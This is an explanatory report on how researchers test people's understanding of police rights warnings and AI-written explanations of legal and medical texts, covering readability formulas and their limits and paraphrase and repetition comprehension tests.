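# Testing whether people understand AI explanations of their rights, risks and obligations

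## Rights texts, AI explanations and what it means to understand them

A rights advisory is a short official text that sets out people's rights when they may need them. The best known is the Miranda warning, which police in the United States read to suspects in custody before questioning them. For decades, psychologists and forensic linguists, who study language in legal settings, have measured how much of such warnings people understand. Their methods could also be used to test whether people understand AI explanations of legal, medical and consent texts. Many people ask for such explanations, and nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether its reader has understood.

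### Police warnings and the waiver of rights

The American warning comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966). Before questioning a suspect in custody, police must tell them that they have a right to remain silent, that prosecutors may use anything they say as evidence against them, that they may have a lawyer present, and that they will get a lawyer if they cannot afford one. The Court did not require specific wording for this content, and Pavlenko (2021), in *Miranda Warnings and Suspects with Limited English Proficiency*, reports that hundreds of wordings are in use. A typical one begins "You have the right to remain silent".

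Police in England and Wales use a single standard caution, printed in *PACE Code C* (2023), the code of practice for police detention. It begins "You do not have to say anything", then warns that it "may harm your defence" to leave out, under questioning, something you later rely on in court, and ends with the statement that anything you do say may become evidence. The warning about leaving something out has no American counterpart. Staying silent is therefore riskier for a suspect in England and Wales than in the United States, where prosecutors generally may not present a suspect's silence after the warning to a jury as a sign of guilt.

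A suspect who agrees to talk waives (gives up) the right to silence. The US Supreme Court accepts a waiver only if the suspect made it "voluntarily, knowingly and intelligently", and nobody can knowingly give up a right they do not know they have. The Court therefore required police to warn suspects that what they say can be used as evidence, because a suspect who is unaware of the consequences of talking has no "real understanding" of the choice. It also required police to tell suspects that they can have a free lawyer if they cannot pay for one, because poor suspects would otherwise often think the right to a lawyer was only for people who can pay.

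Pavlenko cites an estimate that 80% of adult suspects in the United States waive their rights and talk. That figure alone doesn't show that suspects are confused, because some talk out of remorse, and others want to give their side of the story or hope for a lesser charge. Suspects may decide to talk whether they understand their rights fully or not at all, so their understanding has to be tested separately.

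### What people now ask AI to explain

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that produces text from patterns it has learned in large collections of writing. It writes each answer anew, so the same question, repeated or reworded, can produce a different answer (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*). An AI explanation is a summary, rewrite or answer from such a model that tells a layperson what a legal, medical or consent text means. The source text is the law, form or notice that it explains.

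People commonly ask AI to explain legal terms and duties. For *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot for help with it. One of them pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked the chatbot to put it in "normal person language". Most chatbot users consulted other sources too, but they were less likely than others with a dispute to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%), so many had no lawyer to catch a mistake.

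Patients also use chatbots to make sense of test results and explore treatment options, according to Sim's *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI now offers a space in ChatGPT for medical records. A model can also write the document that sets out the risks of an operation. In *Quality of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Versus Conventional Informed Consent Documents in Shoulder Surgery*, Leonidou (2026) used ChatGPT to produce such documents for four shoulder procedures.

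Some tools summarize privacy notices in the browser. The Chrome Web Store lists *Terms & Privacy Smart Summary*, an add-on that finds the terms and privacy policy on a web page and produces a short AI summary that highlights "red flags" for the user to read before agreeing. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) presents a research system with a similar aim and starts from the finding that people rarely read or understand these policies.

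### Four senses of "understood"

People mean at least four different things when they say that someone understood a text. These meanings are easy to tell apart in the sentence "You have the right to remain silent".

**Knowing the words.** The *Guidelines for communicating rights to non-native speakers of English*, written by an international group of linguists, psychologists, lawyers and interpreters called the Communication of Rights Group, list "remain silent" among the rare expressions that people with limited English may not know. The group prefers "You do not have to talk to anyone". "Right" is harder because everybody knows the word as the opposite of left or wrong, but they may have only a vague idea of its legal meaning, which is something the suspect may do and the police must respect. MacNeal's *The Right to Understand Your Rights* describes a 1980 study in which the psychologist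 Thomas Grisso asked 260 adults to restate the warnings in their own words. Although 69% scored seven or eight points out of eight, fewer than half understood the word "right", so apparently a person can restate a warning passably without fully understanding its main noun.

**Grasping what the sentence says.** The sentence gives a person permission to stay silent. Someone can know every word and still misunderstand it, either by taking it as an order to keep quiet until spoken to or by thinking the permission covers small talk but not an officer's direct questions.

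**Seeing what it means for one's own case.** The suspect has to work out what will happen if they decline to answer this officer. The US Supreme Court quoted a script from the police manuals of the time that shows how this can go wrong. The officer concedes the suspect's right to silence, then asks whether the suspect would think the officer had something to hide if their places were reversed and the officer refused to answer. According to the manuals, few people stay silent after that. A suspect who hears this may know every word of the warning and restate it accurately, yet still believe that silence will be punished. The Court listed the fear that silence is "itself damning" among the pressures the warning was supposed to counter.

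In England the same belief would be roughly correct, since silence there can harm a defence. So to mark the answer "it will look bad if I don't talk" right or wrong, a tester needs to know which country's law applies and what else the suspect has heard, as well as the sentence about silence. The warning also leaves out some of what a suspect needs to know. In *Measuring Youth's Knowledge, Comprehension, and Appreciation of Miranda Warnings*, 79% of the young participants knew the consequence of lying to police during an interrogation, but only 12% knew that police may legally lie to them.

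Psychologists have their own terms for this step from understanding a sentence to applying it to a situation. The term in the youth study is "appreciation". Rogers, Otal and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Miranda Acquiescence Questionnaire for Investigating Impaired Miranda Reasoning*, distinguish Miranda comprehension from Miranda reasoning. They used records of 847 pretrial detainees to examine the misperceptions that may lie behind a decision to cooperate with police. They add that research on Miranda reasoning is much more recent than research on Miranda comprehension.

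**Believing that one has understood** is called perceived understanding, which people report or rate themselves. Demonstrated understanding requires a person to do something with the text, such as restate it or apply it to a case. A suspect can be sure they know what "You have the right to remain silent" means and still make any of the mistakes above. The Communication of Rights Group warns that suspects may answer yes to "Do you understand?" out of fear or deference, so a yes is weak evidence even that they believe they understand.

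An AI explanation can help with one of these and not the others. Replacing "remain silent" with "not talk" simplifies the vocabulary and perhaps the sentence, but it doesn't help a suspect who fears the consequences of not talking. That suspect needs to ask "will it look bad if I say nothing?", and a chatbot, unlike a printed card, can respond. Its answer may still be wrong for the suspect's country or case.

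### Text, explanation and reader

How well someone understands a text depends on the reader as well as on how difficult the text is. MIT News reports that non-lawyers recalled about 38% of what they read in a legal document and between 45% and 50% of a plain English version. Lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal document and a little over 50% of the plain version. Plainer wording helped both groups, and lawyers did better than non-lawyers on both texts. Lawyers reading the legal document did about as well as non-lawyers reading the plain version.

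Simpler wording does not always improve understanding. *Assessing the Empirical Upside of Personalized Criminal Procedure* reports an experiment in which comprehension did not differ between several versions of the Miranda warning, even among younger and less educated respondents. A court had found one of those versions inadequate. MacNeal, however, found that college students who read a convoluted South Carolina form answered 80.7% of true-or-false questions correctly, against 92.3% for those who read a plain English version. The wording may have mattered there because the South Carolina form is an extreme case, a single sentence of well over a hundred words.

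MacNeal's more useful result comes from a group of students who read no warning and still scored 87.5%. Neither version of the warning produced a significantly different score. The students knew most of the answers beforehand, so a researcher who had tested only readers of the plain version would have credited the text with knowledge they already had. Prior knowledge is not always so good. Palo Alto University's *Most Americans Do NOT have a Complete Understanding of their Miranda Rights* summarises a study that asked 420 members of the Dallas County jury pool to recall the warning from memory and tested them for misconceptions. The title states the study's conclusion. Whether prior knowledge is good or poor, researchers need a comparison group that has not seen the text, and this applies equally to tests of AI explanations.

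An explanation can also differ in meaning from its source. This problem is older than AI. Under *PACE Code C*, if a suspect does not seem to understand the caution, the officer should explain it in their own words. Suppose the officer says, "You can keep quiet if you like, but we can use anything you do say." The suspect understands this perfectly and can repeat it back, but is still wrong about the caution because the officer left out the sentence about harm to the defence. The fault is in the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it keeps the meaning of its source, including conditions and exceptions.

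Language models can fail in the same way. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews uses of these models from plain language rewriting to consent chatbots. It counts omission among the main failures, along with hallucination, where the model invents content that is not in the source. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of Vietnamese legislation, warns of legal simplifications that are "fluent, plausible, yet inaccurate".

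If a test's questions come from the explanation, the suspect in the example gets full marks. Only questions drawn from the source text, such as what could happen at trial if the suspect holds back an alibi, would expose the missing condition. The users of the browser add-on are in a similar position, because they read the summary but agree to the policy.

### How much of the evidence concerns AI text

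Little of the existing research tests what readers understood. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had people read AI-written text about their rights when dealing with police and then take the tests that psychologists and linguists developed for police warnings.

Most research on AI explanations examines the text without testing readers. *Decode the Law* (2026) scores AI simplifications of legal text with automatic measures of fidelity and readability. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* combines scores for accuracy, readability and consistency on 60 legal articles with an analysis of the models' reasoning errors. Leonidou had twenty surgeons rate the shoulder documents without knowing which ones ChatGPT had written. They rated the AI documents higher on clinical accuracy and the conventional ones higher on communicating risk, but surgeons already know the risks, so their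 ratings cannot show what a patient would have understood from either version. Koliou and colleagues searched the surgical literature through July 2026 and found that direct evidence on AI-assisted consent consisted of simulations and document analyses. Several of the studies they reviewed reported shorter or more readable forms, but none of those studies showed that patients understood more.

*JudgmentLens* (2026) is one exception. It describes a test in which 16 people with no legal education read court judgments both with an AI reading aid and as ordinary PDFs. The researchers scored their comprehension and also asked how well they thought they had understood. This is the right kind of measurement, but the sample was small and court judgments are a different kind of legal text.

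The larger studies of readers mostly concern text that no AI wrote, such as police warnings, legal documents in plain English and privacy policies. For example, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, quizzed 293 parents on the privacy policy of a children's app after showing it in one of six designs, none of which was an AI explanation. The methods in such studies should carry over well to AI explanations, since a test of whether someone can restate a right or apply it works the same way whoever wrote the text. It is less safe to assume that the numerical results carry over, because the conditions differ. A detainee hears a fixed warning once, under stress, from someone who hopes they will talk, while a person using a chatbot at home can reread the explanation, ask again, and may get a different text from the one another user gets.

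## Readability scores

Many studies of AI explanations rely on a readability score, which a formula computes from features such as sentence length and word length, without testing any readers. Researchers and public bodies use these scores widely because they cost almost nothing and take seconds to produce. They often treat the scores as a measure of understanding, but research on police warnings, Navy manuals and contracts gives good reason to doubt that the scores can measure it.

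### How the formula works

The best-known formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is the US school grade at which a person should be able to read the text, so a text at grade 8 should suit a typical 13- or 14-year-old. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, developed the formula for the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the sailors who used them. They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test to find each person's grade level. The same people then read passages from Navy manuals with every fifth word missing and tried to fill the gaps. A passage counted as grade 9, for example, if half of the people who read at grade 9 filled at least 35% of its gaps correctly. Finally, the researchers used regression, a statistical method, to find the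 weights that best predicted each passage's grade from the length of its words and sentences.

A Flesch-Kincaid grade predicts how sailors would do on a gap-filling test, and only roughly, even for the 18 passages used to derive the formula. For 13 of them, the formula's grade is more than one grade away from the grade measured with readers, and the average miss is about two grades, although Kincaid and colleagues wrote that readability formulas are accurate to within one grade. The formula gave a passage on fiber rope a grade of 11.8, compared with 16.1 measured with readers. It gave a passage on when to salute 9.3, compared with 5.8 measured with readers, perhaps because sailors already knew when to salute.

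"You have the right to remain silent" has seven words and nine syllables, or about 1.29 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 2.73 + 15.17 − 15.59, or about 2.3, so a child of seven or eight should be able to read it. "You have no right to remain silent" means the opposite but gets the same grade, because it also has seven words and nine syllables.

The formula also fails to detect improvements. The Communication of Rights Group's preferred wording, "You do not have to talk to anyone", also scores 2.3, although it avoids both "remain silent" and the legal sense of "right". Grisso found that many adults do not understand "right", but the formula rates it as easy as "cat" because both words have one syllable.

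### Grading 560 Miranda warnings

For *An Analysis of Miranda Warnings and Waivers*, Rogers, Harrison and colleagues (2007) collected 560 English-language warnings from across the United States, mostly by writing to sheriffs and public defenders. Few replied, including under 12% of the sheriffs they emailed, and the counties in the survey were larger and richer than other counties. But the warnings' reading levels varied little with county size or wealth, so the low response rate probably did not bias the results much.

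The warnings ranged from grade 2.8 to postgraduate level, and slightly more than half were below grade 6. Grade 6 is a sensible benchmark because about 70% of prison inmates read at or below that level, according to a national literacy survey that the researchers cite. An average for the whole warning hides large differences between its parts. The researchers graded each part separately and also recorded what it left out.

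| Part of the warning | Average length in words | Average Flesch-Kincaid grade | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to silence | 9 | 3.2 | 69.5% did not explain that suspects need not talk or answer questions |
| Use of statements as evidence | 15 | 5.0 | 4.8% did not mention a court or trial |
| Right to a lawyer | 22 | 8.4 | 50.2% mentioned only that the lawyer could be present, not that the lawyer could give advice |
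| Free lawyer for those who cannot pay | 22 | 10.2 | 68.2% did not address whether the suspect might have to pay |
| Right to invoke these rights later | 25 | 9.4 | 22.5% used only legal phrases such as "withdraw your waiver" |

The offer of a free lawyer has the highest reading grade, and it matters most to poor suspects, many of whom left school early, so here the score reflects a real problem. But it misses another problem with the same sentence. About two thirds of the warnings never made clear that the lawyer would be free, and a suspect who hears that the court will "appoint" a lawyer may still expect a bill.

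The score for the right to silence is misleading. This part of the warning has the lowest grade of the five, and by another common formula 93.4% of the versions were at least "fairly easy". Most only state the right. Rogers and colleagues report that in informal surveys, most college students thought a "right" was an option that the court would hold against them if they used it. They call this evidence anecdotal and ask for proper studies. If it is correct, even people with years of education beyond grade 3 misunderstand the sentence with the best score.

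Grades for single sentences may also be unreliable. Researchers generally assume that formulas are less accurate on short passages, and Kincaid and colleagues built theirs on passages that averaged 170 words, while the sentence on the right to silence has nine. Different formulas can also give very different grades. The sentence about evidence averaged grade 9.0 on SMOG, which estimates the level a reader needs for nearly full understanding, and four grades lower on Flesch-Kincaid. A grade is therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the formula.

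### Texts with different scores and the same comprehension

This matters because people do not reliably understand more of the texts with better scores. Eastwood, Snook and Chaulk (2010) tested this directly in *Measuring Reading Complexity and Listening Comprehension of Canadian Police Cautions*. They first assessed 44 Canadian cautions, 19 on the right to silence and 25 on the right to a lawyer, with five measures: Flesch-Kincaid grade, sentence complexity, difficult words, infrequent words and total length. Seven of the silence cautions and none of the lawyer cautions reached acceptable levels on all five measures.

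The researchers then read one of three cautions aloud to each of 121 university students and asked them to explain what it meant. The cautions differed in complexity, but students understood about a third of the content whichever one they heard. In a thesis on Canadian cautions, Chaulk found that adult offenders did about as badly, understanding 30% on average. People who took the test without hearing a caution scored 15%, so hearing it apparently added only about 15 percentage points.

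One possible explanation is that the students were listening, so they couldn't go back over a hard sentence as a reader can. Even a simply worded caution may contain more than people can hold in mind. Rogers and colleagues estimate, from classic research on short-term memory, that a listener can adequately process at most about 75 words, and the average American warning has more than 90. If so, readability might still predict understanding when people read the text themselves.

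Lowering a text's reading grade may not make it easier to understand. In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) rewrote eight passages from a reading test by the usual rules for readable prose. Simpler words alone lowered the average grade from 11.3 to 9.6, simpler sentences alone lowered it to 7.7, and both together lowered it to 5.5. In five experiments, Navy recruits read the passages under different time limits and took different kinds of comprehension test. With one exception, the rewriting made no practical difference to how much they understood.

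The exception was weak readers who answered questions after the researchers had taken the text away. Simplifying the vocabulary was the only revision that helped them, even though it had lowered the grade from the readability formula least. Simplifying the sentences did not help.

George Klare, a leading readability researcher, had argued that rewriting may not help when readers are highly motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time. Duffy and U'Ren therefore chose unfamiliar topics and readers with little motivation, to give the simpler versions the best chance of success. The simpler versions still made almost no difference. Their explanation is that a formula can predict how hard existing texts are without identifying what makes them hard. Careful writers tend to use short words and sentences, but they also organize their material and give examples. Shortening the words in a badly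 organized text improves its score but leaves it badly organized. In a study of lay summaries described in a later section, readers even understood less of the versions that scored as more readable.

### What does make a text hard

The most detailed evidence on legal writing comes from experiments by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English in a collection of about ten million words. Contracts had far more rare words, passive verbs, unusual capital letters and "center-embedded" clauses, which interrupt a sentence between its subject and its verb. In two experiments with 184 people, readers recalled and understood less of contract excerpts with these features than of excerpts without them, and the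 embedded clauses reduced recall the most.

MIT News' *Objection* reprints one of the researchers' examples. The sentence starts with "any payment or benefit by the Company" and inserts a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" before its verb, "would be subject to excise tax". The reader has to remember the subject through the whole definition. The researchers' improved version completes the main sentence first, then gives the definition in two separate sentences.

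This rewrite would also get a better Flesch-Kincaid score, but because its sentences are shorter. Their average length falls from 47 words to 17, which alone lowers the score by nearly 12 grades. Moving the definition to the end of the original long sentence would have removed the interruption without changing the score. The formula also doesn't measure how rare a word is. The researchers found that readers did better with "tenant" and "landlord" than with "lessee" and "lessor", but all four words have two syllables, so replacing them doesn't change the score. By contrast, passive verbs and capital letters made no difference to readers, although guides to plain writing commonly warn against the passive.

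These experiments produced the gain in non-lawyers' recall mentioned earlier. The gain is worthwhile, and larger than any the Navy researchers could show for most of their recruits, but readers still failed to recall at least half of the plain version. This improvement matters for AI explanations because the source texts are unlikely to get simpler. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, analyzed every law that the US Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 and found that they remained full of these difficult structures despite repeated campaigns for plain language. A chatbot that moves a definition out of the middle of a sentence makes the kind of change most likely to help.

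Readability formulas do not measure how well one statement connects to the next, but clearer connections can help readers even when they make a text much longer. *Beyond Readability*, a study of medical documents, tested a doctor's visit notes that had been rewritten to make the links between statements clearer. The rewrite lengthened the notes from 326 words to 1,219, and readers recalled more of them. The same approach helped much less with a document about a clinical trial. Median recall rose only from 9 to 10.5 statements, and readers made as many errors as before.

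Researchers use the term "listenability" for features of wording and organization that make speech easier to follow. In *Advancing legal literacy* (Snook, Luther and colleagues, 2016), 76 students in a mock interrogation heard either a standard Canadian caution or a version with these features. Students who heard the listenable version could explain more of it in their own words. A second experiment, with 80 participants, tested the features separately and in combination. Repeating the rights and organizing them clearly helped most.

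Repetition can help listeners but count against a caution on paper, because it adds length, one of the five measures on which Eastwood and colleagues had marked cautions down. Listenability also has limits. *Cautionary tale*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, tested the Scottish caution and a listenable version of it with people who have intellectual disabilities. They understood little of either version, but all of them claimed to have understood.

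### Scores for AI-written text

Health researchers were quick to try readability formulas on chatbots' writing. In *New Frontiers in Health Literacy*, ChatGPT rewrote 26 texts from reputable health websites "for people with low literacy", three times each. The average SMOG grade improved from 12.8 to 11.0, but the rewrites usually missed the targets for health information. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a 7th to 8th grade level for health materials, according to *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*.

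Most of the improvement came from the hardest originals. Texts at grade 13 or above dropped by 3.3 grades on average, while texts below grade 11 dropped by only half a grade. The share of complex language fell from 22.8% to 14.4%, and passive constructions fell from an average of 4.7 to 1.7 per text. Based on the MIT experiments, the simpler vocabulary should help readers more than the fewer passives. The researchers measured the texts but did not test any readers, so this study cannot show whether it did.

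Cork and Hopcroft (2025), in *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, involved readers. They asked British hospital consultants to write 23 fictional clinic letters in their normal style and had ChatGPT turn each one into a letter for a patient with average reading ability. A clinician found no lost or invented clinical information. The researchers then ran both sets of letters through five readability formulas. Scores on four, including Flesch-Kincaid and SMOG, did not change significantly. The score on the fifth, the Gunning Fog index, fell from 12.4 to 11.4.

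Fifteen patient representatives with no healthcare qualifications saw a much bigger difference. Each read a mix of original and AI letters, but never both versions of the same letter, and rated them on a five-point scale. Average ratings for overall understanding were 3.12 for the originals and 4.46 for the AI versions. They agreed less strongly that they would need a medical professional's help to understand the AI versions (2.23, compared with 3.67 for the originals).

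Cork and Hopcroft attribute the mismatch to length. The AI letters explained more, so they averaged 348 words compared with 244, and the researchers think this also made the sentences longer. They suggest that the Gunning Fog index improved because the AI letters used fewer words of three or more syllables, which the index counts. That can't be the full explanation, since SMOG also counts such words and did not change significantly. With five formulas and only 23 letters, a single modest result (P = 0.02) could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that readers noticed a large improvement that was barely reflected in the scores, if at all.

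It is less certain what the readers noticed. All but two of the originals were addressed to other doctors, and a patient may well prefer a letter addressed to them. This may not be the whole explanation, because ratings for the two originals addressed to patients rose by about as much, from 2.79 to 4.38, but two letters are very few. The representatives were also mostly over 65, and more than half had a degree. The most serious limitation is that the study measured only perceived understanding, because nobody asked the representatives to state the diagnosis or explain what to do next. The study is still good evidence that readability formulas can miss a change that people care about.

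Both studies used versions of ChatGPT that much stronger models have since replaced. A current model may well meet a target reading grade more often, but the experiments with Navy recruits and Canadian students give little reason to think that readers would understand more as a result.

### Using scores to screen texts

Formulas persist because testing readers is slow and expensive. When Duffy and U'Ren wrote their report, the US Navy was adding or revising about 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year, far more than anyone could test on sailors. Two thirds of the US states that then required clear writing in consumer documents used a readability score as the test. Public bodies still set such targets. *How Understandable Are Adjudicative Decisions?* reports that Canada's Social Security Tribunal chose a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9 for its decisions. Chatbots make the problem of scale worse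 because they write a new text for every user, but a program can score each text before it appears.

A score is useful for this kind of screening if people use it only to identify text that is too hard to read. Four of the 560 Miranda warnings required several years of college, and police should rewrite them without waiting for an experiment. Likewise, if a chatbot explains a tenancy agreement at grade 15 to someone who asked for simple language, the explanation probably needs rewriting. A low grade does not show that readers understood the text or that the text is correct.

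Relying on a readability score becomes riskier when the score is also the target. Kincaid and colleagues noted that cutting sentences in two is an easy way to improve a score. Leaving things out is even easier. The standard caution in England and Wales has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 5.2. Removing the caution's most important condition, the sentence about harm to the defence, improves the grade to about 4.5. A model told to write as simply as possible could make the same cut, and the ChatGPT health rewrites did lose some of their key messages.

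## Paraphrase and repetition tests

The most direct way to test what someone understood from a text is to ask them to say it in their own words. Psychologists have used this method to test police warnings since the 1970s. More recently, some linguists have argued for a different test, in which people repeat each sentence exactly as they heard it. People who do well on one test usually do well on the other, but the tests produce different errors, and some of these errors matter more than others for AI explanations.

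### Scoring a paraphrase

To set up a paraphrase task, the tester splits the text into units of meaning, usually clauses. *Everyone has the right to understand* (Pavlenko, Hepford and colleagues, 2020) includes a typical Miranda form with one sentence on the right to talk to a lawyer and have the lawyer present during questioning. That sentence has three units: the suspect may talk to a lawyer, the lawyer may be present, and this applies while the police ask questions.

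The tester presents the warning one sentence at a time, so that the person doesn't have to remember all of it, and asks the person to restate each sentence before moving on. Each unit gets 2 points if the person fully understood it, 1 if they partly understood it and 0 if they left it out or got it wrong. If someone answers, "I can talk to a lawyer, and he comes with me to court," the first unit gets 2 points. The second might get 1, because the person knows that the lawyer can be present somewhere, and the third gets 0, for a total of 3 out of 6.

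Another rater might reasonably give the second unit 0, so at least two people should score the answers independently and check how often they agree. Simple percentages can be misleading here. If most answers are correct, two careless raters who give nearly everything full marks will agree most of the time. A common remedy is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

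If both raters give 2 points to 80% of units, 1 point to 10% and no points to the remaining 10%, they would agree on 66% of units by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Two readings of Grisso's result

Thomas Grisso's paraphrase test is the model for most later ones, and forensic psychologists still use a revised version of it, along with his vocabulary and recognition tests. The original research, *Competence of Juveniles to Waive Rights* (Grisso, 1979), was about young suspects, but Grisso also tested adults to get a standard for judging how well juveniles understood. He carried out parts of the project in halfway houses for adult ex-offenders. The test covered four statements from the Miranda warning, worth two points each, and 69% of the 260 adults scored seven or eight out of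 eight.

The legal scholars Lawrence Solan and Peter Tiersma, whom MacNeal quotes, took this figure to mean that most English-speaking adults "probably understand the warnings". MacNeal replies that the same figure means 20–30% of adults did not understand the warnings well enough to restate them.

Both readings rely too much on the total score. A person who scored six may have restated three rights perfectly and understood nothing about the fourth, which could be the right to a free lawyer. Another person with the same score may only have been a little vague about two of the rights. Even a person who scored seven may have only half understood one right. Researchers need separate results for each right to know how many adults were at risk of giving up a right they didn't know about.

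### A lawyer in prison

In *An illusion of understanding*, Pavlenko, Hepford and Jarvis (2019) compared 82 native speakers of English with 183 advanced second-language speakers. Of these, 41 native speakers and 59 second-language speakers, all university students, took a paraphrase task. The second-language speakers who took it had grown up speaking Arabic or Chinese and were taking English classes at American universities. Participants heard a recorded Miranda warning one sentence at a time, with no replays, and wrote down what each sentence meant. Three raters scored the answers clause by clause, for a maximum of 22 points.

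The researchers set the comprehension threshold at 15, or 68% of the maximum, which was the lowest score among the first-language speakers. Only two of the 59 second-language speakers (3.4%) reached it, although a later account of the study says fewer than 3% did. Eight second-language speakers scored zero. Only four of the 41 first-language speakers got full marks.

Pavlenko (2021), in *Feigned incompetence*, gives the share of people who paraphrased each right correctly:

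| Right | First-language speakers | Second-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| To have a lawyer | 100% | 51% |
| To remain silent | 95% | 24% |
| To use these rights at any time | 98% | 20% |
| To have a lawyer present during questioning | 88% | 10% |
| To have a free lawyer | 98% | 7% |

The sentence on silence has one of the best readability scores in the warning, yet three quarters of the second-language speakers could not restate it. Readability and test results do match for the offer of a free lawyer, which the fewest speakers could restate and which had the worst average reading grade in the survey of 560 warnings.

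Many wrong answers were misunderstandings rather than blanks. Some students heard "a lawyer present" as "a lawyer in prison". Others thought a waiver was a document that protects your rights, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning, or that to "exercise" rights involved physical exercise. Pavlenko and colleagues explain that the students were guessing unfamiliar words from their sound and context, as language teachers tell them to do. The guesses made sense to the students, some of whom rated their own comprehension as high.

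The scoring system hides this because it gives 0 points to both a blank and "a lawyer in prison". A suspect who can't come up with any meaning may realize that they need an interpreter, but one who has found a false meaning has no reason to ask for one, so testers should record false meanings separately. Some false meanings will also occur with written explanations. A reader is unlikely to mistake "present" for "prison" on a screen, but can misread "waiver" or "exercise" as easily as a listener can mishear them.

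The test may have caused part of the gap between the two groups. To paraphrase a sentence, a person has to understand it and then compose a new one, and many language learners understand more than they can express. Pavlenko, Hepford and Jarvis checked for this by giving 12 other second-language speakers a dictation, in which they wrote down each sentence. Raters scored the dictations for meaning on the same scale as the paraphrases, and the scores were similar. The researchers concluded that the paraphrase task had not underestimated anyone's comprehension. However, 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and dictation also requires people to write in English.

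Other evidence suggests that the choice of test does matter. In a New Zealand study by Innes and Erlam, which Pavlenko and colleagues summarize, second-language speakers answered 58–61% of comprehension questions about their rights correctly, compared with 74–90% for first-language speakers. This gap is much smaller than the one in the paraphrase study, but the wording and participants also differed, so the test may not be the only reason.

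The same problem affects native speakers who have trouble with language. In *Miranda Rights Comprehension in Young Adults With Specific Language Impairment*, Rost and McGregor (2013) gave Grisso's tests to 34 young adults, half of whom had this impairment. Those with better language skills scored higher, but a paraphrase score alone can't show whether they understood more or were better at putting what they understood into words.

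### The dispute over repetition

In its 2015 guidelines, the Communication of Rights Group recommends that police ask suspects during the interview to explain each right, and the risks of giving it up, in their own words (Recommendation 6). If a suspect only repeats the words or says nothing, the officer should stop the interview until a professional interpreter arrives. *Miranda Warnings and Suspects with Limited English Proficiency* supports this approach and adds that it also benefits the prosecution, because it makes legitimate convictions harder to overturn on appeal.

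The guidelines cite no research showing that people can repeat a complex sentence without understanding it. This gap matters because some linguists who testify in court have treated Recommendation 6 as a standard for their own profession. American judges can exclude expert evidence if its methods are not generally accepted in the field. A judge who believes paraphrase is the only accepted method may exclude evidence from an expert who used repetition.

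Repetition tests rely on the limits of memory. Eggington and Cox (2013), in *Using Elicited Oral Response Testing to Determine the Need for an Interpreter*, point out that many adults can repeat a seven-digit phone number but not a fifteen-digit card number. The letters FBICIANSADOD are just as hard, unless you recognize the abbreviations of four US government bodies (FBI, CIA, NSA and DOD) and so have only four things to remember. Similarly, a fluent listener stores a sentence as a few meaningful phrases and rebuilds it from them, while a listener who doesn't know the language hears a string of sounds too long to remember.

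Linguists call this test elicited imitation, and they learn most from the errors. One of Eggington and Cox's examples begins "Had I not gone to the store yesterday". A person who repeats this as "If I did not go to the store yesterday" has probably missed that the speaker did go. Testers often make people wait at least two seconds before repeating a sentence, so that its sound fades from memory. It is not certain that this wait is necessary (*The relationship between poststimulus pause, learner proficiency, and working memory*, 2022).

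Experiments with made-up words suggest that people can repeat at most about five to nine syllables of meaningless sound. For real sentences in a second language, the limit seems to be eight to ten syllables. Most Miranda sentences are much longer. Those in the 2019 study averaged about 20 syllables, and the longest had 31. But "You have the right to remain silent" has only nine, and many people know it by heart from television, so repeating it perfectly is weak evidence of understanding.

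Eggington and Cox used a repetition test to assess the English of an African immigrant they call Hamza, who spoke it as a fourth language. Police said Hamza had confessed to sexual battery on a plane. Hamza attempted only four of the 60 sentences and repeated one correctly. Two interviews and an analysis of the police recording also showed that Hamza's English was too weak for an interrogation without an interpreter. The prosecutor dropped the charge after Hamza had spent more than five weeks in jail.

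The repetition test thus gave the same result as slower methods and cost much less. But it measured Hamza's general English, so it could not show which rights Hamza had misunderstood. It is also a rough measure. When Cox and a colleague gave a computer-scored version to 179 students, the scores explained about 47% of the variation in their speaking levels.

### Comparing the two tests

Akbary, Benzaia and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the utility of elicited imitation as a measure of listening comprehension*, gave the same people a repetition test and a paraphrase test. Forty-two second-language and eight first-language speakers heard 30 everyday sentences. They repeated the sentences on one day and paraphrased them aloud a day or two earlier or later. Scores on the two tests correlated above 0.90, and the researchers concluded that both tests measure the same ability.

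A correlation this high shows that the tests rank people in nearly the same order. This is more likely in a group that ranges from struggling learners to native speakers, because the best will do well on almost any language test and the weakest will do badly. A court needs to know whether one person understood one sentence, and the tests could give different results on that even if the overall scores match.

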